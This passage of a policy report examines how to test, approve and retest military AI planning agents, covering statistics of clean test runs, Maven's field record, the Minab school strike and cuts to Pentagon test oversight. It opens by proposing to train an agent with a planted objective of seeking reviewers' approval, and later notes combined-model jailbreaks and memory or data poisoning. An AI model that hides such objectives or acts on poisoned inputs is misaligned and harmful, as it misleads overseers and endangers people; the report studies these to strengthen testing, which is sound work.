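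An experiment could settle much of this. A developer would train one version of the brigade's agent to seek its reviewers' approval and leave another version unaltered. Several staffs would then use one or the other in exercises, under the proposed limits and without knowing which they had. If no more harmful plans reached the units from the altered agent than from the ordinary one, officials could field an agent with that much authority and worry less about its goals. If more did, they would have to tighten the limits or find a test that reliably catches the altered agent. Testers could also use the pair to evaluate any candidate test by counting how often the altered agent passes, a rate for which the calculation above used an invented figure. The developer should plant the objective in several ways, given what *AuditBench* found about training methods, but an objective that arose by accident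 might still be harder to catch.

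## Do test results still hold in the field and after an update?

Test results showing how often an agent fails cover one version of it on one set of exercises. The official who approves the agent needs to know how often it will fail in other operations, including some that are months away, when the agent may run on a different model. How well the results predict this depends first on how many separate situations the testers tried.

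### What a clean record rules out

As with the claim about weak bridges, the chance that *n* independent runs of the brigade's agent show no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the true failure rate. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the number of clean runs that rules out a failure rate of *p* or more with 95 percent confidence:

> *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
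|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.2 percent (one in 500) | 1,497 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 |

To rule out a failure rate of 1 percent or higher with 95 percent confidence, testers need 299 runs with no failures, or 473 runs if they allow one. They have to set the number of runs and the number of allowed failures before testing starts. If they keep adding runs until the record looks good, they will pass bad systems more often than the 5 percent of the time that this confidence level allows.

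Runs are independent only if the result of one gives no hint about the result of another, and test teams break this condition whenever they reuse scenarios. They have good reason to reuse them, because a realistic scenario takes days to write and a repeat costs almost nothing. But an agent that mishandles a river crossing once will probably mishandle the same crossing again. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if repeats of a scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios and 1 if all repeats come out the same. With *m* scenarios run *k* times each, the runs are worth roughly

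> *mk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 3,000 runs made of 100 scenarios repeated 30 times, with a correlation of 0.5. They count as 3,000 / 15.5, or about 194. A clean record then rules out a failure rate of about 1.5 percent, when 3,000 independent runs would have ruled out 0.1 percent. More repeats barely help, since at this correlation 100 scenarios can never count as more than 200 runs. Running 1,000 scenarios three times each takes the same 3,000 runs and counts as 1,500.

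The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide for test records with no failures. Testers also can't estimate the correlation from such records, because there are no failures to cluster. They have to use results from an earlier version that did fail, or a graded score such as how many minutes late each convoy arrives.

The brigade claimed that fewer than one plan in 500 (0.2 percent) uses a bridge that is too weak, based on 2,000 test plans without that error. If those plans came from 100 exercise orders tried 20 times each, they provide only as much evidence as about 190 independent plans, which is enough to rule out error rates above 1.6 percent but not to support the brigade's claim. The claim may still be true.

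Task length causes a separate problem. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 50 steps without an error only about 61 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). To complete 99 percent of 50-step plans without an error, it must get each step right about 99.98 percent of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one. Real agents sometimes catch their own mistakes, but a wrong fuel figure early on can also spoil everything after it. Testers therefore have to run whole planning sessions and can't extrapolate from a benchmark of single answers.

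Small differences are even harder to measure in teams of agents. Richard and colleagues cite a review in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. If a program pays for a better arrangement of agents based on such evidence, the measured improvement may be only random variation.

### From the exercise to the field

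Running more tests on the same exercise data makes the estimate more precise for that exercise only. The standard military example of a system failing under different conditions is an experimental Air Force target-recognition program that Major General Daniel Simpson described in December 2021. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported that the program was trained on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile. It did well in perfect conditions, but when the sensor's angle changed, it was right only about 25 percent of the time. Even then, in Simpson's words, quoted in Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* (2021), it was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". Simpson blamed the training data. The program's confidence gave operators no warning that conditions differed from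 those it was trained on.

Early figures for the Maven targeting system show a similar drop. Its overall accuracy of about 60 percent fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Military Times. Both examples involve older image recognition, so they are weak evidence of the error rates of systems in use now. But they show why a single overall score is a poor basis for approval, since a unit that fights mostly in bad weather would get the lower accuracy.

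Language models make mistakes that are harder to see. In an Air Force experiment called DASH, AI tools wrote more attack plans than human planners, and wrote them faster, but some of the plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives one official's example of a weapon with an infrared sensor assigned to a target under cloud. The same plan would have passed if every scenario in the experiment had taken place under clear skies.

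Reliability also depends on the task. Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which frontier models made things up in 27 to 85 percent of short factual queries and, at worst, invented answers about 94 percent of the nonexistent things they were asked about. Suppliers have replaced many of those models, but the spread is still a reason not to use a score on one kind of question to predict the score on another.

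A clean record of 2,995 runs rules out a failure rate of 0.1 percent only if inputs arrive in the same proportions as in the test, and an enemy can change those proportions. If one false bridge report in 10,000 fools the agent, an enemy who finds that report can send it every night. Tests of hostile manipulation should therefore measure the effort an attack takes instead of a failure rate.

Few results of this kind are public for military agents. The most instructive comparison is a 2024 experiment, described by Richard and colleagues, in which an attacker got unsafe outputs less than 3 percent of the time from each of two models separately, but 43 percent of the time by using them in combination. Those models did not form a military planning system, so the numbers won't carry over, but the brigade's program clearly can't rely on security tests of the model alone. Attackers can also plant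 false information in an agent's memory to influence its later plans. The National Academies committee was also concerned that, although retraining on new field data normally improves a model, corrupted or poisoned data can make it much worse, possibly without anyone noticing.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Maven had its largest known use in the American air campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Kane and Chaudhry report that Maven produced roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that the whole campaign included 13,000 strikes in 38 days. They say Anthropic's Claude generated targets through Maven, but the New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven to identify points of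 interest and does not directly create targets.

On the first day, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Two officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) said the preliminary findings of a US military investigation held the United States responsible. The article put the dead at 175 or more, most of them children, while a UN mission reported 157 deaths. Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. Lawmakers demanded the findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). On October 23, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) still described the inquiry as unpublished.

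The cause is in dispute:

- In March, sources told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the fault lay with the people who compile target lists. On this account the site was a fixed target chosen in advance, and the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving ones.
- An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the systems involved were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder.
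- CNN's sources said that the target-development platform had displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency", as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relates.
- Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes. David Petraeus, a retired general with no stated part in the inquiry, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision.

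The later reports could all be true. An outdated record could have gone into Maven, Maven could have recommended the site with a warning attached, and an officer could have approved the strike without checking. In that case, the database, the recommendation and the review all failed, and each needs a different test. A test of how well Maven recognizes objects in images might have caught none of these failures.

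Albergotti suggests that AI would probably have avoided the error, since comparing satellite images or doing a simple internet search would have revealed the school. Critics blame the strike on trust in AI. Neither side can establish its view from one strike, even with the full findings. They would need to know how many of the 13,000 strikes hit the wrong target and how often a similar campaign without AI would have done so, and nobody has published either number. Until somebody does, Minab shouldn't count for or against approving another system. Testers can still base an exercise on the reported failure. They could leave a destroyed bridge marked as open in the brigade's database, attach a warning that the record is old, and see whether the agent or the reviewing officer stops the convoy.

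### How an approval ages

If the reports about old intelligence are right, the entry for the Minab site was once correct and nobody rechecked it. A test approval can become outdated in the same way. Kane and Chaudhry call "test now, deploy forever" obsolete for generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) similarly lists rapid configuration changes among the factors that make it harder to generalize from particular tests, though it leaves the testing of generative AI to later editions.

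Programs usually retest when somebody declares a new version. But several of the changes that affect the brigade's agent may never show up as one:

| Change | Who makes it | Does the version record show it? |
|---|---|---|
| New base model | Supplier | Usually |
| New hidden instructions or filters | Supplier or contractor | Only if they report it |
| New tool or data feed | Contractor or brigade | Only if somebody logs the connection |
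| Longer planning history | The agent, through ordinary use | No |
| New terrain, season or enemy tactics | Nobody on the program | No |

Stored history is the most awkward of these. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains a naval task group's picture of the situation from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences and the sensors' observations without marking which is which, so the relieving officer can't tell them apart. The brigade's agent could likewise infer from a missing status report that a road is closed, and store that inference. Three weeks later, it may be routing every convoy around a road that was open all along, while the configuration record still matches the system that passed its tests.

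Freezing the memory or clearing it periodically would help, but the staff wants an agent that remembers earlier sessions.

### Expiry, triggers and a frozen twin

Richard and colleagues conclude that fielding should be a continuing decision. Where testers can't produce the evidence in advance, the approval should state what would end it, and a named person should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the brigade, the approval might lapse after six months, or sooner if the supplier changes the model, the contractor adds a tool, or the brigade moves to a new theater. The named person has to know when any of these happens, because otherwise the agent could keep running after its approval should have ended.

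Some triggers should be based on the agent's behavior, because undeclared changes won't set off the others. To use them, testers first need to measure how much the agent's behavior varies when nothing has changed, by running the same tasks many times with the same model, configuration, tools and starting memory. Monitoring software then compares the fielded agent's behavior with that baseline.

One proposed method compares two patterns of tool use with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which on the usual scale runs from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with nothing in common. Suppose that in testing, 60 percent of the agent's lookups went to status reports, 30 percent to logistics feeds and 10 percent to the operations order. In the field, the shares are 60, 38 and 2 percent. The agent has nearly stopped reading its orders, but the divergence is only about 0.02. Someone who knows the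 work therefore has to decide which changes matter and set separate alarms for them.

Richard and colleagues warn that a baseline that updates itself can also absorb a slow decline until bad behavior looks normal. They propose pairing it with a fixed reference. One option is to keep a frozen copy of the agent exactly as the testers approved it, with its original memory, and periodically give it and the fielded agent the same live requests. If their plans diverge, accumulated history is a likely cause. The divergence might be an improvement, because the fielded agent has learned about the area since approval, so officers still have to judge the plans. With a hosted model, keeping the frozen copy also requires a contract that keeps the old version available.

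Monitoring errors in the field can be a slow way to detect that an agent has got worse. Suppose the approved agent makes a serious error in 0.2 percent of its plans, officers notice half of those errors, and the approval lapses if they notice three in 30 days. At 20 plans a day, an agent whose error rate hasn't changed has about a 2 percent chance of triggering this alarm in a given month. If the error rate rises fivefold, to 1 percent, the chance is still only about 58 percent. The alarm is worth having, but the brigade should still retest the agent after any change it knows about.

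For planned changes, Richard and colleagues cite an arrangement that American regulators use for medical devices. The developer specifies in advance what it may modify and how it will check the result, and the regulator authorizes those modifications once. The brigade's program could use this arrangement for new map symbols or faster database queries, and exclude any new base model.

Finally, someone has to be able to correct the agent without rebuilding it. Deleting the false note about the closed road isn't enough if the agent has already copied it into a summary or passed it to another agent. Richard and colleagues find that current designs often fail to carry a correction through to every copy. Going back to an earlier snapshot removes the error but also erases everything useful the agent has stored since.

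### When the base model is replaced

After its dispute with Anthropic, DoD recently moved Maven, a system in wartime use, from Claude to other models. Under Secretary Emil Michael said on September 10 that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", that users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", and that they found Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A month later, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

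These statements show that users will work with the new models and that the service kept running. They don't show whether the new models make more mistakes, or different ones, because users can prefer a fast, fluent system that is wrong more often. DoD may have classified results that show this. Michael also wants several models available so that the military never again depends on one. That is sensible, and Richard and colleagues also recommend a mix of suppliers because systems built on the same model can all fail together. But each model then needs its own test results.

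If the brigade's supplier replaces the base model, some of the old evidence remains valid. The checker that blocks moves stripping the main effort's screen is ordinary code, so its test results hold as long as the agent's output keeps the same format. Test results for the data feeds also hold. The error rates, the baseline for variation and the results of attacks on the agent are no longer valid, because they describe the old model's behavior. The figures for how many bad plans officers catch are also doubtful, because officers learned to spot the old model's mistakes, and the new model may produce different mistakes or more persuasive explanations for them.

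The brigade could keep the old version in use and bring in the new one by stages:

| Stage | What the new version does | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Plans past exercises that the old version also planned | It is no worse than the old version, including under attack |
| Shadow, 15 days | Plans alongside the old version, with nobody acting on its plans | 300 plans without a serious error |
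| One battalion, 30 days | Plans administrative moves, with some bad plans mixed in | Officers catch as many bad plans as before |
| Whole brigade | Does all approved tasks | Approval lapses after six months or at the next trigger |

The shadow stage uses real requests, which give a model little sign that it is being tested. At 20 plans a day, it produces just enough plans to rule out a 1 percent rate of serious errors, and somewhat too few once testers allow for plans that belong to the same operation. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent would take 150 days. With a new model every four months, the brigade would get that result a month after the version it tested was out of date. Evidence for rates that low has to come from replayed and simulated operations, where testers can run thousands of plans in a few days. Use in the field can only check whether the simulations were realistic.

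If the tests are ready beforehand, the replay and shadow stages could fit within the 30 days that DoD's strategy allows between a model's public release and its deployment, but the whole sequence could not.

### How much re-testing is enough?

Nobody yet knows how large a change in a system's behavior should trigger retesting. Richard and colleagues call this the primary unresolved issue. The National Academies committee thought the answer depends on users as much as on testers, and that users will compare an AI system with how the job was done before. To make that comparison, the brigade would need to know how often staffs without the agent send convoys the wrong way, and few units are likely to have that figure.

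Statistics can settle part of the question. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 1 percent to 2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, testers need about 1,800 independent runs of each version. To detect a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, they need about 18,500 of each.

Running both versions on the same scenarios usually takes fewer test runs, because testers can ignore every scenario on which the two agree. Suppose the versions disagree on 15 scenarios and the new one fails 12 of them. If the two were equally good, the chance of the new one failing at least 12 would be about 2 percent. That is enough to hold back the update, whatever the overall failure rates are.

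DoD would have to test any rule that lets some changes skip the full set of tests, because statistics can't determine which changes should qualify. For a few years, programs would run the full set after every change, including those the rule classifies as minor, and record whether the agent got materially worse. If the rule classifies 59 varied changes as minor and none makes the agent materially worse, DoD can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of such changes are harmful, as far as the full tests can detect harm. A program that makes 15 minor changes a year would need about four years to reach 59, so programs would have to pool their records.

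DoD could use the Maven migration for an early comparison between old and new models. It would need only Claude's saved outputs and the inputs that produced them. It could run the new models on the same inputs and have analysts grade all the outputs without knowing which model wrote each one. If nobody saved those records, the comparison became much harder once DoD stopped running Claude.

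## Who can say no, and what does a gate cost?

Even a careful comparison of Maven's old and new models would change nothing unless an official with the authority to hold back the new models had to act on it. The people in DoD who know most about a system's faults usually cannot stop it, and the department has reduced the number of these people since May 2025.

### Deciding, advising and waiving

| Decision | Who can say no | Who advises | Who can set the condition aside |
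|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Operational sponsor | Users | The sponsor, by rewriting it |
| Test strategy | Decision authority, and DOT&E for programs on its oversight list | Under secretary for research and engineering, on smaller programs | Barrier Removal Board, if no statute requires the test |
| Contract terms | Contracting officer | Testers and program manager | Contracting officer, by amending the contract |
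| Release of a software version | Official named in the user agreement | Operational testers, and DOT&E for programs on its list | The officials who agreed the criteria |
| Full-rate production of a major weapon | Milestone decision authority | DOT&E | Only Congress can lift the duty to test first |
| Fielding of an autonomous weapon | Three senior reviewers | A standing working group | Deputy Secretary, for urgent need |
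| Update of fielded software | Program manager | Testers | Program manager |

DOT&E can reject a weak test strategy, but it cannot make anyone act on test results. Its influence comes from access and publicity. The U.S. Code lets the director take views straight to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. DOT&E also reports to Congress, and a critical report can embarrass a program even if the milestone authority ignores it.

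DOT&E can only report, so it loses much of its power when fewer people can read its reports. By July 31, 2026, all of its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of the two armed services committees, released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The letter points out that the law requires an unclassified, unrestricted version of any report that is classified or restricted, and it asks what analysis led to the removal.

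Testing could also become less independent. The Senate committee's defense bill would make the commander of a proposed robotics command the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The officer responsible for getting these systems into use would then also run the tests that could block them.

### The cut to the test office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop every function not required by statute. Military Times (2025) reported that the office would keep 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Hegseth also ended its contractor support, most of which came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that manages DoD's raw test data.

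Accounts of the cut range from half to three quarters because they start from different staff counts. A defense official counted 94 people at work before the order, 82 of them civilians. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 126 authorized civilian posts, some of them presumably vacant. The office has since recovered a little. The staffing figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 civilian posts in January 2026.

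Over the same period, DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programs to 173. Some of the dropped programs had finished testing, and DoD had canceled or merged others, so the staff cut does not explain the whole drop. The shorter list still has nearly four programs for each authorized civilian post, up from about two. Staff told GAO that they had to cover kinds of warfare they did not know well, and that they could not access the institute's test data for roughly two months. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, the reorganization abolished two directorates, one of which had handled emerging technologies, presumably including AI.

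Oversight is thinnest for the programs DoD is trying to move fastest. In February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and early fielding, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". It did not identify a weapon with such shortfalls, but they would also be harder to find with fewer people looking.

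Hegseth's memo cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office, and said these slowed the delivery of good weapons. It said the cut would save more than $300 million a year. In a speech that November he gave a broader reason: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." But DoD measures much of that operational risk through operational tests. Former senior defense officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that the cut could speed up fielding, but at the risk of losing independent oversight. In their letter, the lawmakers complained that DoD had still not shown Congress any analysis to justify the cut.

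A proposed budget cut followed a year later. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists the operational test account at $348.7 million in fiscal year 2025 and $336.1 million in 2026, and requests $112.4 million for 2027, two thirds less than in 2026.

Congress has supported the office more strongly in its statements than in its funding. In January 2026, appropriators praised its value in preventing the "catastrophic failure" of weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Boost Key Pentagon Test Office Slashed by Hegseth* (2026), and gave the account about $18 million more than the White House had requested. The defense authorization act for 2026 also requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director's duties. Yet the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) subcommittee draft for 2027 provides $127.4 million, which is $15 million above the request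 and restores only about 7 percent of the reduction.

### Three of ten posts

DOT&E covers weapons and other large programs. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division has a broader task, which is to build trust in military AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. GAO examined that work in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026. In February, CDAO officials had told GAO about 378 AI uses across DoD, and they thought the true number was probably higher. The division had filled three of its ten authorized posts, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest while DoD restructured the office.

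That restructuring also moved the CDAO lower in the hierarchy. Until August 2025, the CDAO reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, but it now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. The purpose was to drive AI adoption, according to the memo quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). That under secretary also runs the Barrier Removal Board, so a dispute over whether to move quickly or wait for evidence may now be settled within one office.

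GAO also found that the working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of DoD told the auditors that during the gap they had run into problems other members could have helped with. The council still has no charter, and Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that GAO thinks it could lapse again. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work in DoD's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

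GAO auditors asked ten parts of DoD about one AI use each. Four said their system had no requirements matching DoD's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The ten cases cannot represent all 378, and the survey ended months before Hegseth's January strategy, so it doesn't measure that strategy's effects. But an office that does not know whether it will monitor a system cannot count on catching its faults once it is in use.

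GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. DoD agreed with both recommendations, which remained open in late October. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out older recommendations on coordinating AI work and on the AI workforce. Filling all ten posts would improve the advice that programs receive, but it would not create a gate, because the division has no power to stop a program.

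### Do tests make programs late?

DoD's case for fewer gates assumes that they cause much of the delay. For hardware, the best evidence points mostly the other way.

GAO's 2006 assessment of major weapons found that development costs had grown by about 5 percent on average in programs that began full development with mature technology, and by about 35 percent in programs that began without it. All of these programs had passed a milestone, so the expensive mistake was often approving a program too early. The comparison is observational, so immature technology may not explain the whole difference. An ambitious program may both rely on unproven technology and run over budget for other reasons.

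In 2011, DOT&E examined 67 major programs that had schedule or cost problems. Tests had revealed poor performance in 56 of them, while difficulty in carrying out the tests, such as a shortage of range time, had contributed to delay in only eight. DOT&E had an obvious interest in that result, but a team that reported to DoD's acquisition chief the same year also found no significant evidence that testers typically add unplanned cost or delay.

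Advocates of speed can fairly object that these counts are weaker evidence than they seem. When a test finds a fault and the program spends a year repairing it before fielding, the fault makes the repair necessary, but troops wait because the gate requires the repair to come first. Whether the wait was worthwhile depends on the severity of the fault, which neither review measured. Both reviews also concern an era of ships, aircraft and radios, and don't cover the network authorizations that can now delay software for two years.

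A gate can cause delay simply by having too few people. In the simplest model of a queue, an office receives λ requests a month at random and can handle μ a month on average, and the average time from request to answer is

> 1 / (μ − λ) months

An office that receives eight requests a month and can handle ten takes half a month on average to complete each one. If it loses 15 percent of its capacity, leaving 8.5 a month, the average rises to two months. The office can avoid the queue by examining fewer programs, as DOT&E now does, but then it misses more faults. Cutting testers therefore speeds up a program only if the program is no longer required to wait for them.

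The lawmakers' letter cites another GAO report, from December 2025, in which GAO favored a different remedy. GAO wanted DoD to involve testers early and test in rapid cycles, and found that DoD's policies for most weapons spending largely omitted these practices. A fault is usually cheaper to repair if testers find it during design than after production has begun.

### A gun and an intelligence system

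The Army's Sergeant York was a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis. Its early failures, along with the M16 rifle's malfunctions in combat, helped persuade Congress to create DOT&E in 1983, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. The Army was already buying the gun by then. In August 1985, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled it because its small advantage over existing weapons did not justify the further cost. Operational tests had supplied the evidence, but the Secretary had to make the decision. DoD had spent about $1.8 billion, much of which an earlier test would have saved.

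After an operational test in 2012, DOT&E judged DCGS-A, the Army's main intelligence software, not effective, not suitable and not survivable. Because of that result, DoD removed the top secret component, but it still approved the reduced version for full deployment that December. Meanwhile, the Army delayed or refused several requests from units in Afghanistan for a commercial product from Palantir that many users preferred. This is a reason to judge gates both by the poor systems they let through and by the good ones they block.

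### Software that DoD can switch off

The brigade's agent resembles DCGS-A far more than the Sergeant York. If the agent fails, nobody has to scrap manufactured hardware, and an administrator can in principle disable it within a day. A wrong approval is therefore easier to reverse, which weakens the case for treating every release like a production decision.

Quick removal helps only after someone has noticed the fault, however. Suppose a faulty version makes *m* plans a day and a share *p* contain a serious error. If detection takes *D* days and removal takes *W*, the expected number of bad plans is

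> *mp*(*D* + *W*)

If the agent produces 20 plans a day with an error rate of 1 percent, a brigade that takes 45 days to detect the fault and one day to remove the agent gets about nine bad plans. If removal took 30 days, it would get 15. If detection took ten days and removal one, it would get about two. Reviewing officers would catch some of these. For a system that DoD can switch off quickly, money spent on detection usually prevents more bad plans than money spent on faster removal.

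Switching a model off is also much easier than doing without it. DoD allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which commanders had come to rely on. A brigade that has stopped practicing manual planning may keep using an agent it doubts. It could measure its dependence on the agent by turning it off without warning during an exercise and timing how long the staff takes to produce a sound plan.

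Some harm remains after the agent is removed. A convoy may already have left, secret data may have leaked, or the agent may have written false notes into other systems. The hardware record is therefore a good guide to the consequences of late discovery, a weaker guide to wasted production money, and almost no help with an office tool whose mistakes someone can correct the next morning.

### The price of each mistake

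An official can err by approving a faulty system for use or by refusing a sound one. How much doubt the official should accept depends on the relative harm of these two errors.

Take an office assistant that helps write the reports Congress demands from DoD, of which there were about 1,400 in 2020. Under Secretary Emil Michael said AI had sharply reduced the time they take, Fortune (2026) reported. Compare it with a targeting aid, and let officials choose between fielding each system now and testing it for a month first. Let *q* be the chance that the system has a serious fault, *B* the benefit of a month's use if it is sound, and *H* the harm it would do before withdrawal if it is faulty. If the test would certainly find the fault, fielding now is better when (1 − *q*)*B* is greater than *qH*, which means when

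> *q* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

The figures below are invented. The assistant saves 20 hours per report, or about 2,300 hours a month. The targeting aid handles 1,000 targets in the month. Staff without it choose the wrong target 1 percent of the time, staff with a sound version 0.5 percent, and staff with a faulty version 5 percent.

| | Office assistant | Targeting aid |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of a month's use if sound | 2,300 staff hours | 5 fewer wrong strikes |
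| Harm before withdrawal if faulty | 1,000 staff hours | 40 more wrong strikes |
| Field now if the chance of a fault is below | 70 percent | 11 percent |

On these numbers, DoD should release the assistant even if it is more likely than not to disappoint, provided it has passed a security check, because nobody can take back leaked data. DoD should withhold the targeting aid unless it already has good evidence that the aid is sound.

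War changes the second result. If a sound aid also found missile launchers before they fired, and officials judged the lives saved equal to preventing another 35 wrong strikes, *B* would rise to 40 and the threshold to 50 percent. This is the best argument for allowing waivers in an emergency, but it requires officials to weigh their own soldiers' lives against those of civilians abroad. Delaying a targeting aid to test it does the least harm in peacetime, when there are no strikes and a month's delay means losing little beyond practice with the tool.

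Test quality matters as much. If the test finds only a share *c* of serious faults, the threshold becomes *B*/(*B* + *cH*). With the original figures and a test that finds one serious fault in five, the threshold for the targeting aid rises from 11 percent to about 38 percent. Waiting for a poor test makes sense only when officials already have strong doubts, and in that case they should probably ask for a better test.

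### Records that could settle the dispute

Neither side can now show how often DoD makes either mistake with AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) urged agencies to collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases. For this dispute, the most useful record would log every AI release that officials approved, limited, delayed or refused, along with the evidence they had and what happened afterwards. The incident repository in the Senate committee's bill would cover the failures, but not what DoD loses by waiting.

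Programs should also divide each delay into time spent waiting for testers, running tests, repairing faults and waiting for a signature. If most of the delay is spent waiting for testers, DoD needs more testers. If most is spent on repairs, whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how serious the faults were. A test that takes weeks and has not found a serious fault in years is a candidate for removal, but only after someone has planted a few faults to check that the test can find them.

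Wrong refusals are harder to count because nobody sees what a rejected system would have done. For lower-risk software, DoD could address this by staggering the release. Suppose it gave a new version of the planning agent to ten of 20 brigades, chosen at random, while the other ten kept the old version during two months of independent testing. If each brigade produced 20 plans a day, each group would produce about 12,000. If the plans were independent, that would be more than enough to detect a rise in serious errors from 1 to 2 percent, though not from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. DoD could also compare the two groups' planning times to measure what the second group lost by waiting. For a targeting aid, it would have to run the same comparison in exercises.
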